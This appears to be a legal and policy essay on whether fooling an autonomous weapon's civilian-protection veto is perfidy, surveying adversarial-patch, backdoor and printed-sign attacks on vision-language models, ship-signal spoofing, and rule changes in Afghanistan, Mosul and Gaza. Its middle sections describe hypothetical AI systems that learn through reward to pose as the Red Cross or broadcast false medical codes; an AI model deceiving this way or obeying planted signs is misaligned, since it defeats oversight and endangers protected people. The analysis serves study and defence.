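White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that deceiving a machine is still perfidy. On their functional reading, a machine "relies" on a signal if the signal makes it hold back an otherwise lawful attack. The machine is carrying out a decision that people made in advance, so deceiving it defeats their attempt to obey the law. They add that the rule against perfidy exists to keep protective signals reliable, and false signals undermine this whether a person or a machine receives them. The compliance paradox is another reason they want such deception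 banned.

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) preferred the opposite reading, that "adversary" in Article 37 means a human, because a machine only executes its programming and cannot be fooled. He offered this as a preliminary view and accepted that the machine could instead be seen as an extension of its user's will. He has since co-written the functional argument that "the law does not require a human to be deceived", so the 2024 article is no guide to his present view. Other lawyers still defend the earlier reading.

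Price makes the fullest case that deceiving a machine is not perfidy. The treaty refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and he argues that only people have either. The International Criminal Court's definition of the war crime and the American law on military commissions both require the deceiver to have invited the belief of "one or more persons". A court might therefore accept the functional reading of the treaty, find that a state had broken Article 37 by deceiving a machine, and still be unable to convict anyone of the war crime.

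The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts also split over whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. They considered malware that poses as a manufacturer's update, enters an enemy official's pacemaker and kills the official. Most thought this was perfidy. A minority, with whom Price agrees, thought it was not, because perfidy betrays an adversary's confidence and only a human can have confidence.

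Price tests his own view with three versions of the pacemaker attack:

- The pacemaker installs the false update automatically. No human is deceived, so there is no perfidy.
- The owner approves the update on a phone. A human is deceived, so there is perfidy.
- The malware changes the settings so that the phone never asks. Again there is no perfidy.

The official dies the same way each time, and in the third version the attacker avoids the rule by taking away the owner's chance to refuse. Price calls this the strongest objection to his view. He answers that perfidy is wrong because of the deception, not the death, since the law already allows attacks on enemy officials of this kind. Killing one without deceiving anyone does not reduce people's trust in each other's signals.

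Price also compares computer security to passwords. The law lets a soldier use a stolen enemy password, because armies can guard their passwords and change them. That comparison suits a pacemaker better than a veto. Hospitals cannot keep changing the red cross or hide it from the enemy, because it works only if everyone recognises it. He makes this point himself about flags and emblems that people see, and it seems just as true when a camera detects them.

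Another of his arguments weakens when applied to a veto. He observes that the pacemaker accepts the update after checking a few technical conditions, without judging whether the update is civilian. But programmers write a civilian-protection veto so that the weapon holds fire when it detects protected status.

Price also worries that a broader rule would outlaw most cyber operations, since malware nearly always hides among civilian code. White, Kwik and Velenczei largely avoid this problem by counting deception as perfidy only when it triggers legally required restraint. A pacemaker that installs an update is not holding back from an attack, so their definition may not cover that case.

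The human-only reading also gives odd results when people and machines work together. Suppose a sergeant in the defenders' command post had seen the label "medical convoy" on a screen and decided not to intervene. The convoy would then have deceived a human, and Kwik accepted in 2024 that perfidy is easier to argue in such a case. If the sergeant had not looked at the screen, the same attack might have been lawful, and the people who sent the convoy could hardly have known whether anyone would look.

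Even if perfidy requires deceiving a human, the convoy probably broke the law. Additional Protocol I recognises certain light, radio and electronic signals as well as painted emblems, and Article 38 forbids their misuse. If the humanitarian codes were among those signals, broadcasting them was unlawful whether a human or a machine received them. The charge would be less serious than perfidy. ICRC's *Misuse (of the emblem)* notes that the treaty makes perfidious use of an emblem a grave breach, its most serious class of violation.

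### A signal no human would recognise

Suppose that instead of humanitarian codes, the convoy broadcasts a burst of radio noise that means nothing to a person but makes the enemy's classifier label it a medical convoy. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat this like a false emblem, because the attackers engineered the signal to produce a protected label and then exploited that label. On the human-only reading, the attackers have deceived no one. Article 38 probably does not apply either, since noise is not a recognised signal. The attack would then be a lawful ruse, although it worked in the same way as the first one.

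This is the strongest case for the functional reading, but also the one where perfidy is hardest to distinguish from camouflage. Armies may lawfully try to avoid notice. Henderson and colleagues discuss an underwater drone shaped like a fish, which an enemy might ignore because it seems harmless. They consider this closer to camouflage than to perfidy, because the disguise does not imply any legal protection. By the same reasoning, a pattern that makes a classifier detect only an empty road is camouflage, but a pattern that makes it detect an ambulance is not, because ambulances are legally protected.

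Kwik distinguishes someone who knowingly makes a system output a protected label from someone who only wants it to output anything but "soldier". An opponent may not know which label a pattern produces. Engineers who had captured a drone and could read its software might see "medical vehicle, 97%" on the screen, while engineers who tested patterns from a distance would learn only that the drone flew away. If both groups used the same pattern to get close and kill people, perfidy would be much easier to prove against the first, so a careful opponent might prefer not to find out which label its pattern produces.

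Kwik similarly asks whether it is human shielding to use a pattern that makes a weapon falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound. His first instinct is that it is not, because no real civilian is put in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either side. An opponent who can fake a crowd has less reason to seize real civilians, so a strict ban on fake crowds could increase the incentive to take captives.

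### Deception that nobody ordered

All these cases assume that a person chose the trick. In a Lieber Institute post, Kwik and Wiese describe a network-defence program that learns to pose as the Red Cross without anyone deciding that it should. Its designers give it only the goal of minimising successful attacks and let it create decoys, and it learns from past data that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible but do not report that it has happened.

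Suppose the program loses one point for each successful intrusion, and there are ten a week when it uses ordinary decoys but four when it poses as the Red Cross. It will learn to pose as the Red Cross unless its designers deduct more than six points a week for doing so.

The disguise would not be perfidy, since nobody intended to betray the enemy's trust and a purely defensive program kills no one. But Kwik and Wiese conclude that it would still break Article 38, because that ban does not depend on intent or result. An army could therefore violate the ban without anyone in it knowing, and it would not matter whether the disguise fooled a human analyst or another program.

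Kwik and Wiese think it would probably be lawful for the program to pose as an ordinary civilian network instead, as long as it only defended itself. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an emblem online. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on whether an email that falsely appears to come from an icrc.org address breaks the rule, even though it would fool many readers.

Kwik and Wiese suggest training the program not to imitate certain names, signs and internet addresses. Such a list would stop the obvious disguises, but a program that still gained from looking humanitarian might learn to copy network traffic patterns that are not on the list, much as the convoy's designers found their burst of noise.

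It would be more serious if an armed vehicle learned to do the same, for example by discovering in simulated battles that broadcasting a medical code lets it get closer before firing. White, Kwik and Velenczei's definition covers only deliberate deception, so it excludes such cases, and they ask what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply. The first incident might be an accident, but commanders who read the logs and sent the vehicle out again unchanged would find it much harder to deny that they intended the result.

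### Proving it, and settling the law

Even if every lawyer accepted the functional reading, a state could still blame the deception on its system's learning. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that investigators testing that excuse would need access to the system, the expertise to understand it and insight into how its designers built it. After a battle, investigators might have only burnt wreckage to examine. The side that was fooled could keep logs of the signal its weapon received and the label the weapon assigned. Investigators could tell from those logs that the deception worked, but not whether anyone planned it.

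States could settle the legal question without waiting for a case. Price accepts that the *Tallinn Manual* majority's view would become customary law if enough states followed it because they believed the law required them to. The clearest evidence of states' views would be military manuals that said whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. Silence after an incident is much weaker evidence, as the reaction to the Colombian rescue shows.

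A court would need to decide whether deceiving a machine counts as perfidy only in the unusual case where no human had seen the false report. Otherwise, judges could convict under the ordinary rule. The International Criminal Court would also have to address the words "one or more persons", which its member states could amend.

Price would rather change the emblem rule so that it also covers images designed to look like a protective emblem to a machine. Prosecutors would not have to show that a machine believed anything or that anyone died. But the change would not cover fooling a classifier that recognises civilians by their clothes or movements, because civilians have no protective emblem to imitate.

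## How easily sensors and classifiers can be made to report protection that is not there

The dispute over perfidy matters in practice only if opponents can fool a weapon's software. Researchers have often made image-recognition software fail, but most of their tests try to hide an object from it. Very few try to make it report a protected person or object that is not there. Printed patterns meant to fool overhead cameras have also often failed outdoors.

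### Why a classifier errs on patterns that people ignore

Engineers train a classifier to recognise ambulances from thousands of labelled pictures, not from a description. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly match those on the pictures. Any feature that separates the ambulances from the other vehicles in those pictures can then raise the score for "ambulance". A red cross will probably raise it, but grey ground may too if most of the ambulance pictures show ambulances on tarmac.

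A blizzard makes people as well as software more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, but Kwik points out that software can also fail where no person would expect it to. A model that copes with heavy snow may go wrong because of a bumper sticker. An adversarial input is designed to exploit such a weakness. In one experiment he describes, changes too small for a person to notice made a classifier mislabel images completely.

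Those researchers could edit the image files, but fighters usually have to change the physical scene, and distance, angle, light and the camera all alter a pattern before the software processes it.

Armies also have less training data than makers of consumer software. Kwik notes that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce compared with those of dogs. A small dataset probably contains more accidental cues, and it may not include an ambulance that is covered in mud or missing a door.

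An opponent who can tamper with the training pictures can create a weakness, called a backdoor, and may not need to find an existing one. The software works normally until it receives a chosen trigger, so ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. Researchers built a classifier of handwritten numbers that reported an 8 whenever one particular pixel was present. Kwik imagines a weapon secretly trained to label everyone in sunglasses a civilian, but he cites no case of a backdoor in a weapon.

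### What the opponent wants the software to report

Kwik sorts these tricks by the result the opponent wants. Some opponents want the weapon to fire at its own side, at civilians, or at anything that wastes ammunition. Others only want it to perform badly enough that its owner stops trusting it and withdraws it, which he calls "random drop". The rest want to stop it from firing at them, which they can do in three ways that affect a veto differently.

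| Aim | What the software reports | Effect on the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the target | Empty ground, or anything except a target | The veto has nothing to block |
| Get the target labelled as protected | An ambulance, a civilian or Red Cross staff | The veto blocks the attack |
| Add civilians who are not there | A real target surrounded by people | The veto blocks the attack if the estimated harm is too high |

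Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, calls the last of these "gaming targeting obligations".

Making a classifier choose a particular wrong label is probably harder than making it miss the right one. Suppose a classifier has 100 labels, one of them "soldier" and three of them protected. A soldier who wants to hide succeeds if the software chooses any of the other 99 labels, or none, but a soldier who wants protection needs it to choose one of the three. A high success rate at hiding is therefore a poor guide to how often the same method could produce a false report of protection.

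### The turtle and the stop signs

The best-known demonstration did produce a specific label. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that was meant to make a classifier report a rifle. Of 100 photos taken from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object and two as a turtle. It also labelled a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photos. It had labelled ordinary printed versions of both objects correctly every time.

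Even the failures often produced labels close to the chosen one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. A near miss might be enough to trigger a veto. An opponent who aimed for "ambulance" and got "fire engine" could still stop an attack if the weapon spared both.

Another group altered stop signs in 2017 so that a classifier misread them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran that group's videos through two standard detectors, which found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The original test had used pictures cropped tightly around each sign, but a detector first has to find the sign in a whole street scene, and it rarely draws its box in exactly the right place. Lu and colleagues thought it would be hard to make a pattern that still worked despite those shifts and changes in distance and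 angle.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) contradicted their reply less than a year later in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They allowed for such changes and made one of the same types of detector miss a stop sign in about 85% of video frames indoors. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with a poster over the sign and 63.5% with stickers. The poster also made a second detector, for which it was not designed, miss the sign in 40.2% of outdoor frames. These results held only up to about 30 feet. They also got a detector to report a stop sign where there was none, but called that result preliminary.

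Commercial products were harder to fool than laboratory software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods of hiding traffic signs from the recognition systems in four car models from brands that sell well in the United States. Two of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car had an effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But a method that worked could work every time, so an opponent who found one that worked on a particular weapon could rely on it until engineers changed the software.

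### Tests from the air

A drone usually observes its target from above and from much further away than 30 feet. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, tested printed patterns in the Californian desert for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They fixed patches four feet square to a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and filmed mostly from 400 feet. The patches did not hide the Jeep or make the software report objects that did not exist in any frame.

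The same patches did produce false detections when the researchers photographed them close up with a phone. The team suspected that scale was the problem, and in one digital example, shrinking the patch by about a tenth removed its effect. They had not optimised the patches for the test site or explored the possibilities systematically, so a well-funded opponent might do better.

Printed patterns have worked better when the camera was lower. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results that it credits to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, in which cars were filmed from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The patterns cut the detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. If the detector normally scored a car at 0.9 and needed 0.5 to report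 it, a cut to 20% would hide the car, but a cut to 75% would not.

Strips laid on the ground around a car worked best in digital tests, but a sheet on the roof generally worked better outdoors, where the strips' position relative to the car is harder to control. Even a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's confidence by 29% in the digital tests, so part of the effect came from covering the car.

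In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how height and angle matter. They used simulated flights and a roof decal limited to colours their printer could reproduce. The software had to mark which parts of the image belonged to a vehicle.

| Simulated height, camera almost directly overhead | Attempts in which the decal hid the vehicle |
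|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all heights, the success rate was 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead, and it fell to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered much less. Against detectors that draw boxes around objects, the decals did little better than an ordinary decal of the same size.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two model cars and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photos within the simulated range of heights and succeeded only once, at closer range. If the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would happen one time in 20, so the test cannot rule out the 12.1% that the simulation predicted for near-overhead views.

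All but one of these aerial tests measured only whether objects could be hidden from detection. In the desert trial, the researchers also looked for detections of objects that were not there, but they did not try to produce a protected label.

### Tests of a false label

The test closest to a false claim of status used writing that anyone could read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied drones and cars controlled by vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. In one simulated task, a drone had to find a particular police department's patrol car. The researchers put the department's name on a black civilian sports car, and the model identified it as the police car. Across many scenes, such lettering succeeded up to 95.5% of the time.

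Printed signs also worked in a physical test, in which a model controlled whether a robot car stopped for another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly sent the car ahead in about 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% with a sign on the obstacle. One answer included the danger of a crash but interpreted the sign as meaning that it was safe to proceed. The signs worked less well on a second model, InternVL, which sent the car ahead in 54% of cases.

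GPT was also easier to fool than InternVL in scenes the researchers had not designed the text for. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT's better reading, which fits the compliance paradox. Newer models can probably read signs even better, which may offset any improvement in their ability to question them.

A veto that relied on such a model might likewise be fooled by the word "ambulance" on an ammunition lorry, although the test used a police car rather than a hospital and involved no weapon. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's task and could try out signs on it beforehand, which may be difficult with a military system.

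Classifiers have also given an attacker's chosen label to images that do not look like the labelled object to people. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes designs that people see as logos or graffiti but recognition systems read as a particular road sign, and reports that they were highly effective on two commercial car systems. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a classifier gives a generated picture of a cat and a minivan a 97.8% probability of showing an ambulance. "Ambulance" was only one of the possible labels in that research, and the picture existed only as a digital file. With another method tested, "ambulance" was only the classifier's third guess.

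Opponents may not need a specially designed pattern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Likewise, a painted red cross is easier to make than a pattern designed for one classifier, and it may also fool the people who review the video. Fighters have more reason to use a hidden pattern when they want to fool the weapon without showing human observers a forged emblem.

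### False signals from ships and aircraft

The crew of a ship or aircraft can send out a false identity by radio without having to fool a camera. Most large ships broadcast their name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and many aircraft use a similar system called ADS-B. Both were designed to prevent collisions, and their ordinary messages carry no proof of who sent them.

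In June 2021, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that someone had falsified the tracks of two NATO warships, Britain's HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen. AIS data showed them leaving Odesa, Ukraine, at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Live webcams showed that both ships had stayed in Odesa.

Whoever did this invented a threat, but the same kind of message could describe a missile boat as a hospital ship, and a weapon that relied on the broadcast would hold fire. This deception does not depend on a weakness in machine learning, so a better classifier would not help unless the weapon also compared the broadcast with what its radar and cameras detected.

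A false position is easier to expose than a false identity. Webcams showed where HMS Defender was, but a small boat posing as a medical launch may be transmitting its true position, so checking its location would not reveal the false identity.

### What spoofing does to trust in the veto

Spoofing reduces the commander's trust in every veto, including the correct ones. In an invented example, 50 of a weapon's 1,000 encounters involve something protected and 950 involve military targets. The classifier recognises 95% of the protected cases, which gives 47.5 correct vetoes on average, and wrongly vetoes 2% of the military targets, or 19. About 71% of vetoes are then correct.

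If a tenth of the military targets try spoofing and 60% of those attempts succeed, spoofing adds 57 false vetoes, and ordinary mistakes add about 18 among the other targets. Only about 39% of vetoes are then genuine, although the weapon protects civilians and hospitals as well as before.

| Military targets that try spoofing | Attempts that succeed | Genuine vetoes | False vetoes | Share of vetoes that are genuine |
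|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.5 | 19 | 71% |
| 10% | 6.67% | 47.5 | 25 | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 47.5 | 75 | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 47.5 | 298 | 14% |

The second row uses the success rate that Wang and colleagues found for hiding road signs from commercial cars. At that rate, spoofing would hardly change what a commander can infer from a veto. The 60% in the third row is above the success rate of any of the printed patterns from 40 metres or higher, but below that of the lettering in simulation.

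A commander who learns that most vetoes are false may want to ignore them. In the third row, ignoring them would allow attacks on 75 more military targets, but also on about 47 protected people or objects.

The army could instead raise the confidence score required for the weapon to hold fire, but a clean forgery can score higher than a real ambulance covered in mud. The table below still assumes spoofing at a tenth of military targets and uses invented error rates for three settings.

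| Certainty needed for a veto | Protected cases recognised | Spoofing attempts that succeed | Ordinary mistakes | Share of vetoes that are genuine | Protected cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 2% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Medium | 80% | 45% | 0.5% | 46% | 10 |
| High | 60% | 30% | 0.1% | 50% | 20 |

Moving from the low setting to the high one exposes eight times as many protected people and objects, yet half the vetoes are still false. To make vetoes more reliable without exposing more protected people and objects, the weapon needs new information that separates real protection from fake.

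### How well the defences work

A second type of sensor can supply such information. It should be most useful against false detections of civilians, since a pattern that makes a camera report a crowd on a roof gives off no body heat. It is less useful against a false ambulance. A thermal camera can confirm that a vehicle is present and has a warm engine, but as Hinck and colleagues pointed out, armies use the same armoured vehicles for medics and for combat.

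Adding a second sensor can also weaken protection if the weapon holds fire only when both sensors report that a target is protected. If each recognises 95% of real ambulances and their mistakes are unrelated, both will recognise only about 90%, so about twice as many will be missed. A more cautious weapon would hold fire if either sensor reported protection and refer any disagreement to a person. The second sensor can be deceived too. Burbano and colleagues cite work in which researchers fed false shapes to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

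Looking again from another position should help against flat patterns. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal stopped working when the camera was far enough to one side. Flying lower for a closer look could backfire, since the decal worked best at the lowest heights. A painted red cross would remain convincing from any angle the camera could see it from.

Whether a weapon stores past detections also affects how easily it can be spoofed. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly store a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the software at every moment when it could detect the sign, but a false sign needs to be detected only once. A veto that stayed on after one detection could likewise be triggered by a single false one.

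Suppose a forged pattern produces a protected label in 10% of looks, and the weapon takes 20 independent looks. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the weapon instead required the label in at least ten looks, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. But a real ambulance that the software recognised in 40% of looks, perhaps because of smoke, would meet that stricter rule only about a quarter of the time. The calculation also overstates how well the stricter rule resists forgery, because successive video frames are alike and a pattern that works in one will often work in the next.

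A stored list of known sites can compensate when a camera misses something. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) notes that a car with a map of traffic lights can allow for a light that its camera fails to detect. A weapon that stored the positions of hospitals could spare them even if someone had covered their emblems. The list is much weaker evidence that an unexpected red cross is fake, because no army has a complete list of clinics and ambulances. Authenticated emblems would reduce this problem for the organisations that had them.

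Engineers have proposed other remedies, including software that finds and removes suspicious patches. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that decals limited to printable colours and coarse shapes may be harder for some of these programs to find, but they did not test any. Woo and Lee discuss defences, and Burbano and colleagues propose some, but neither group tested them. Another remedy is to alter each picture at random before classifying it, but Athalye and colleagues found that patterns built to survive such changes can defeat it. A veto could also ignore all writing, but then it would ignore the word "hospital" on a real hospital's roof.

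### A field test that would settle the matter

A better test could be modelled on the desert trial and would need no live weapons. A drone carrying the complete veto system would approach real ambulances, ordinary lorries, lorries with a painted red cross, and lorries with patterns designed to make the system label them as protected. Other lorries would carry meaningless patterns of the same size, to show how much of any effect came from covering part of the vehicle. Separate trials would compare patterns meant to make the system detect a crowd that isn't there with real groups of volunteers.

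The researchers would vary the height, angle and weather, and repeat every approach with each defence on and off. They would record whether the weapon would have fired, as well as the score in each frame. They would also have to count the real ambulances and people that the system failed to protect.

The number of flights matters more than the number of frames. Woo and Lee's outdoor results cover more than 7,000 frames, but only three cars. If a pattern never worked in 59 independent approaches, researchers could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below about 5%. To show that it was below 1%, they would need 299 approaches without a success. Testing every combination of five heights and three angles to the 5% standard would take 885 approaches for each kind of pattern.

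A separate team should design the deceptions and have time to change them after each round. Some members would know the software, and others would learn only whether the drone turned away, as a real opponent might. The organisers could publish the success rates but keep the successful patterns secret until engineers had fixed the weakness.

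## Whether exploitation has led armed forces to loosen their rules

A commander who learns that most of a weapon's vetoes are false may want to relax the veto, and supporters of loosening think armies should do so. Armies have long faced a similar choice about the orders they give human troops, and the history of those orders is the closest available evidence. It could show that exploitation came before a loosening, that officials gave exploitation as their reason, or that exploitation caused the change. These are separate findings, and causation is much the hardest to establish.

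### Afghanistan from 2009

US and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 64% of them in air strikes, according to United Nations figures reported in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to limit airstrikes in Afghanistan to help reduce civilian deaths* (2009). Insurgents killed another 1,160. Pilots already had to try milder measures before bombing, such as flying low over the enemy. In late 2008, General McKiernan also ordered troops to minimise the need for deadly force.

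His successor, General McChrystal, went further in July 2009, two months after the Farah strikes. In a tactical directive, he told troops not to fire on buildings where insurgents might be sheltering among civilians unless the troops were in imminent danger. Troops who could move away safely were to do so. Commanders also had to use several sources of intelligence to check that buildings were clear of civilians. According to the U.S. Air Force account of the directive, troops could bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions.

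A reporter asked McChrystal's spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, whether the tighter rules would encourage insurgents to take cover behind civilians. "They already are," Smith replied. He said insurgents fired from villagers' homes to make the troops escalate. NATO's chief spokesman in Afghanistan, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, said the tightening reflected an understanding that the Taliban deliberately staged attacks that would lead to civilian deaths. Officials therefore cited exploitation as a reason to hold fire more often, which makes sense against an opponent who benefits from civilian deaths.

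McChrystal's main reason for restraint was strategic. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) quotes his argument that NATO would win by separating insurgents from the population, not by counting dead Taliban. He accepted that restraint would put troops at risk but thought an alienated population would endanger them more.

Research gives that view some support. Felter and Shapiro report that in Iraq, the median incident in which coalition forces killed civilians led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province in the following week. In Afghanistan, a study by the NATO-led force's own advisers found that attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks after the force killed civilians. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* describes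 an analysis of 25,000 clashes that found a similar pattern. These studies estimate the effect of civilian deaths, not of the directive. Heavy fighting can also cause both civilian deaths and later attacks, and statistical controls may not fully account for this.

Civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force fell. Los Angeles Times' *New U.S. tactics said to reduce Afghan civilian deaths* (2009) reports far fewer in the first eight weeks, and War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* puts the reduction at 69% by 2012. Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* also finds an overall decline between 2010 and 2013, though it differed between air power and ground operations. According to Type Investigations (2013), a study for the US military concluded that the directives were less effective than they should have been. Total civilian casualties kept rising until 2014, mainly because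 of insurgents.

The effect on the troops is harder to judge. Christopher Kolenda, who wrote the War on the Rocks article, is a former task force commander who advised three of the force's commanders and helped shape the reforms. He calculates that the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first such directive. But the rate rose sharply in between, including in 2009. Kolenda thinks this was most likely because newly arrived troops were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. McChrystal's directive also took effect in 2009, so it could be another explanation, and comparing 2006 with 2012 doesn't separate the two. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* says that no empirical evidence supports the claim that protecting civilians put US forces at great risk. That is a fair criticism of those who make the claim, but it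 doesn't show that the directive led to no soldiers' deaths.

### The revision of August 2010

General Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and revised the directive a month later. By then, critics were complaining that troops could not get air support. US officials said the revision might address concerns that some troops had avoided calling in aircraft even when appropriate, according to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*.

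Petraeus had found that some commanders were adding restrictions of their own. DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010) lists a new provision forbidding this without his approval. He also raised the standard of protection in one respect. Kolenda writes that troops now had to establish that no civilians were present before using air strikes or artillery, except in self-defence. A retired US Air Force general told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference" from McChrystal's approach. In the text the Department of Defense published, Petraeus told troops both to take the fight to the enemy and to protect the Afghan people.

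The revision loosened the rules as some units were applying them, but the written standard stayed about as strict or became stricter. Officials said the problem was that troops were too cautious, not that the Taliban were hiding behind civilians, although the Taliban's doing so could make excessive caution more harmful. Between 2010 and 2012, Afghan civilian deaths caused by international forces fell by 41%, and American deaths per deployed soldier in ground fighting fell by 22%. Because Petraeus both tightened and loosened the directive, neither side of the argument can use those figures as evidence.

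Commanders kept revising the directive without abandoning it. In November 2011, the NATO-led force's headquarters announced a new version by General John Allen, which updated one that Petraeus had issued that July (ISAF, 2011).

A clearer loosening came in 2017, when the first Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. President Trump said that August that he had lifted restrictions that kept commanders from fighting fully and swiftly. From 2016 to 2019, the number of civilians killed by international air strikes rose by about 330%. The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020), which summarises research from Brown University, attributes the rise to the relaxed rules. According to The Intercept (2025), attacks and reports of civilian casualties also rose sharply in Somalia and Yemen after Trump relaxed targeting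 principles. Relaxed rules can lead to more civilian deaths by allowing more strikes, by making each strike more dangerous, or both, and the total number of deaths doesn't show which.

### Mosul, 2016 and 2017

Islamic State fighters held civilians in Mosul as shields from the start of the battle in October 2016. At first, a coalition strike cell away from the front had to approve most air strikes. In December Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition, let more of the American officers advising Iraqi units call in strikes themselves.

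Officials said the change was meant to get help sooner to Iraqi troops, whose progress had slowed and whose losses were heavy. According to a later Pentagon budget document, Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service, which led much of the assault, suffered battle losses of 40%. American commanders denied that they had loosened the rules of engagement. They were technically right, because they had changed who could approve an attack and not what troops could attack, but a faster decision leaves less time to notice civilians.

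On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district to kill two snipers. US investigators concluded that the strike killed more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. They blamed the deaths on explosives that Islamic State had put in the house, but some residents disputed this. Neither the Iraqis nor the Americans had known the civilians were there, and bad weather had interrupted aerial surveillance for the previous two days. A slower procedure might have caught the mistake, but only if it had led someone to check for civilians by other means.

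About two weeks later, a coalition spokesman said that fighters were now smuggling civilians into buildings where aircraft could not see them, hoping the coalition would bomb the buildings. Hidden civilians can't deter an attack, so this tactic works better against an attacker who checks less, which is a reason to tighten the approval of strikes.

The Associated Press estimated in December 2017 that the battle for Mosul had killed at least 9,000 civilians, about a third of them by coalition or Iraqi bombardment. The assault moved from eastern Mosul to the denser west in February 2017, so the rise in deaths early that year cannot be attributed to the new procedure alone.

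### Israel after October 2023

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the day of Hamas's attack, 7 October 2023, the Israeli army let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike on a wide range of targets, including junior fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected to hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but rarely ten or more. The Israeli magazine +972 had already reported limits of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for strikes on junior fighters, and more than 100 for strikes on some senior commanders. The army replied to those earlier reports that it assessed the expected harm from each strike individually.

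The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said it had kept to the law. It attributed the change to the scale of Hamas's attack, fighters' efforts to hide among civilians, and the tunnels under Gaza. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an armed force officially citing exploitation to explain looser rules.

It is doubtful that exploitation caused the change. Israel had accused Hamas for many years of hiding among civilians, but had kept stricter limits. The new factor was the 7 October attack, which killed about 1,200 people, and the order followed within hours. A defender of the army could say that after the attack, it could no longer tolerate the handicap of fighting an enemy hidden among civilians, in which case exploitation was part of the cause. Hamas kept using civilian buildings, but the Times also reported that the army began to tighten the limits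 that November, while leaving them looser than before the war.

By the truce in late November 2023, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 14,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians. Israel had lost about 70 soldiers in the ground operation. Nobody can tell from these totals how many people would have died under the old limits, because the army was also attacking far more targets than in earlier wars.

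### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The most recent American change began with the staff who apply the rules. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, and later opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how staff watched who went in and out of a building, estimated how many civilians were nearby, and asked whether a smaller bomb would do. Some also argued against proposed strikes to test the reasoning behind them.

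The plan was already behind schedule when the new administration arrived. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed it.

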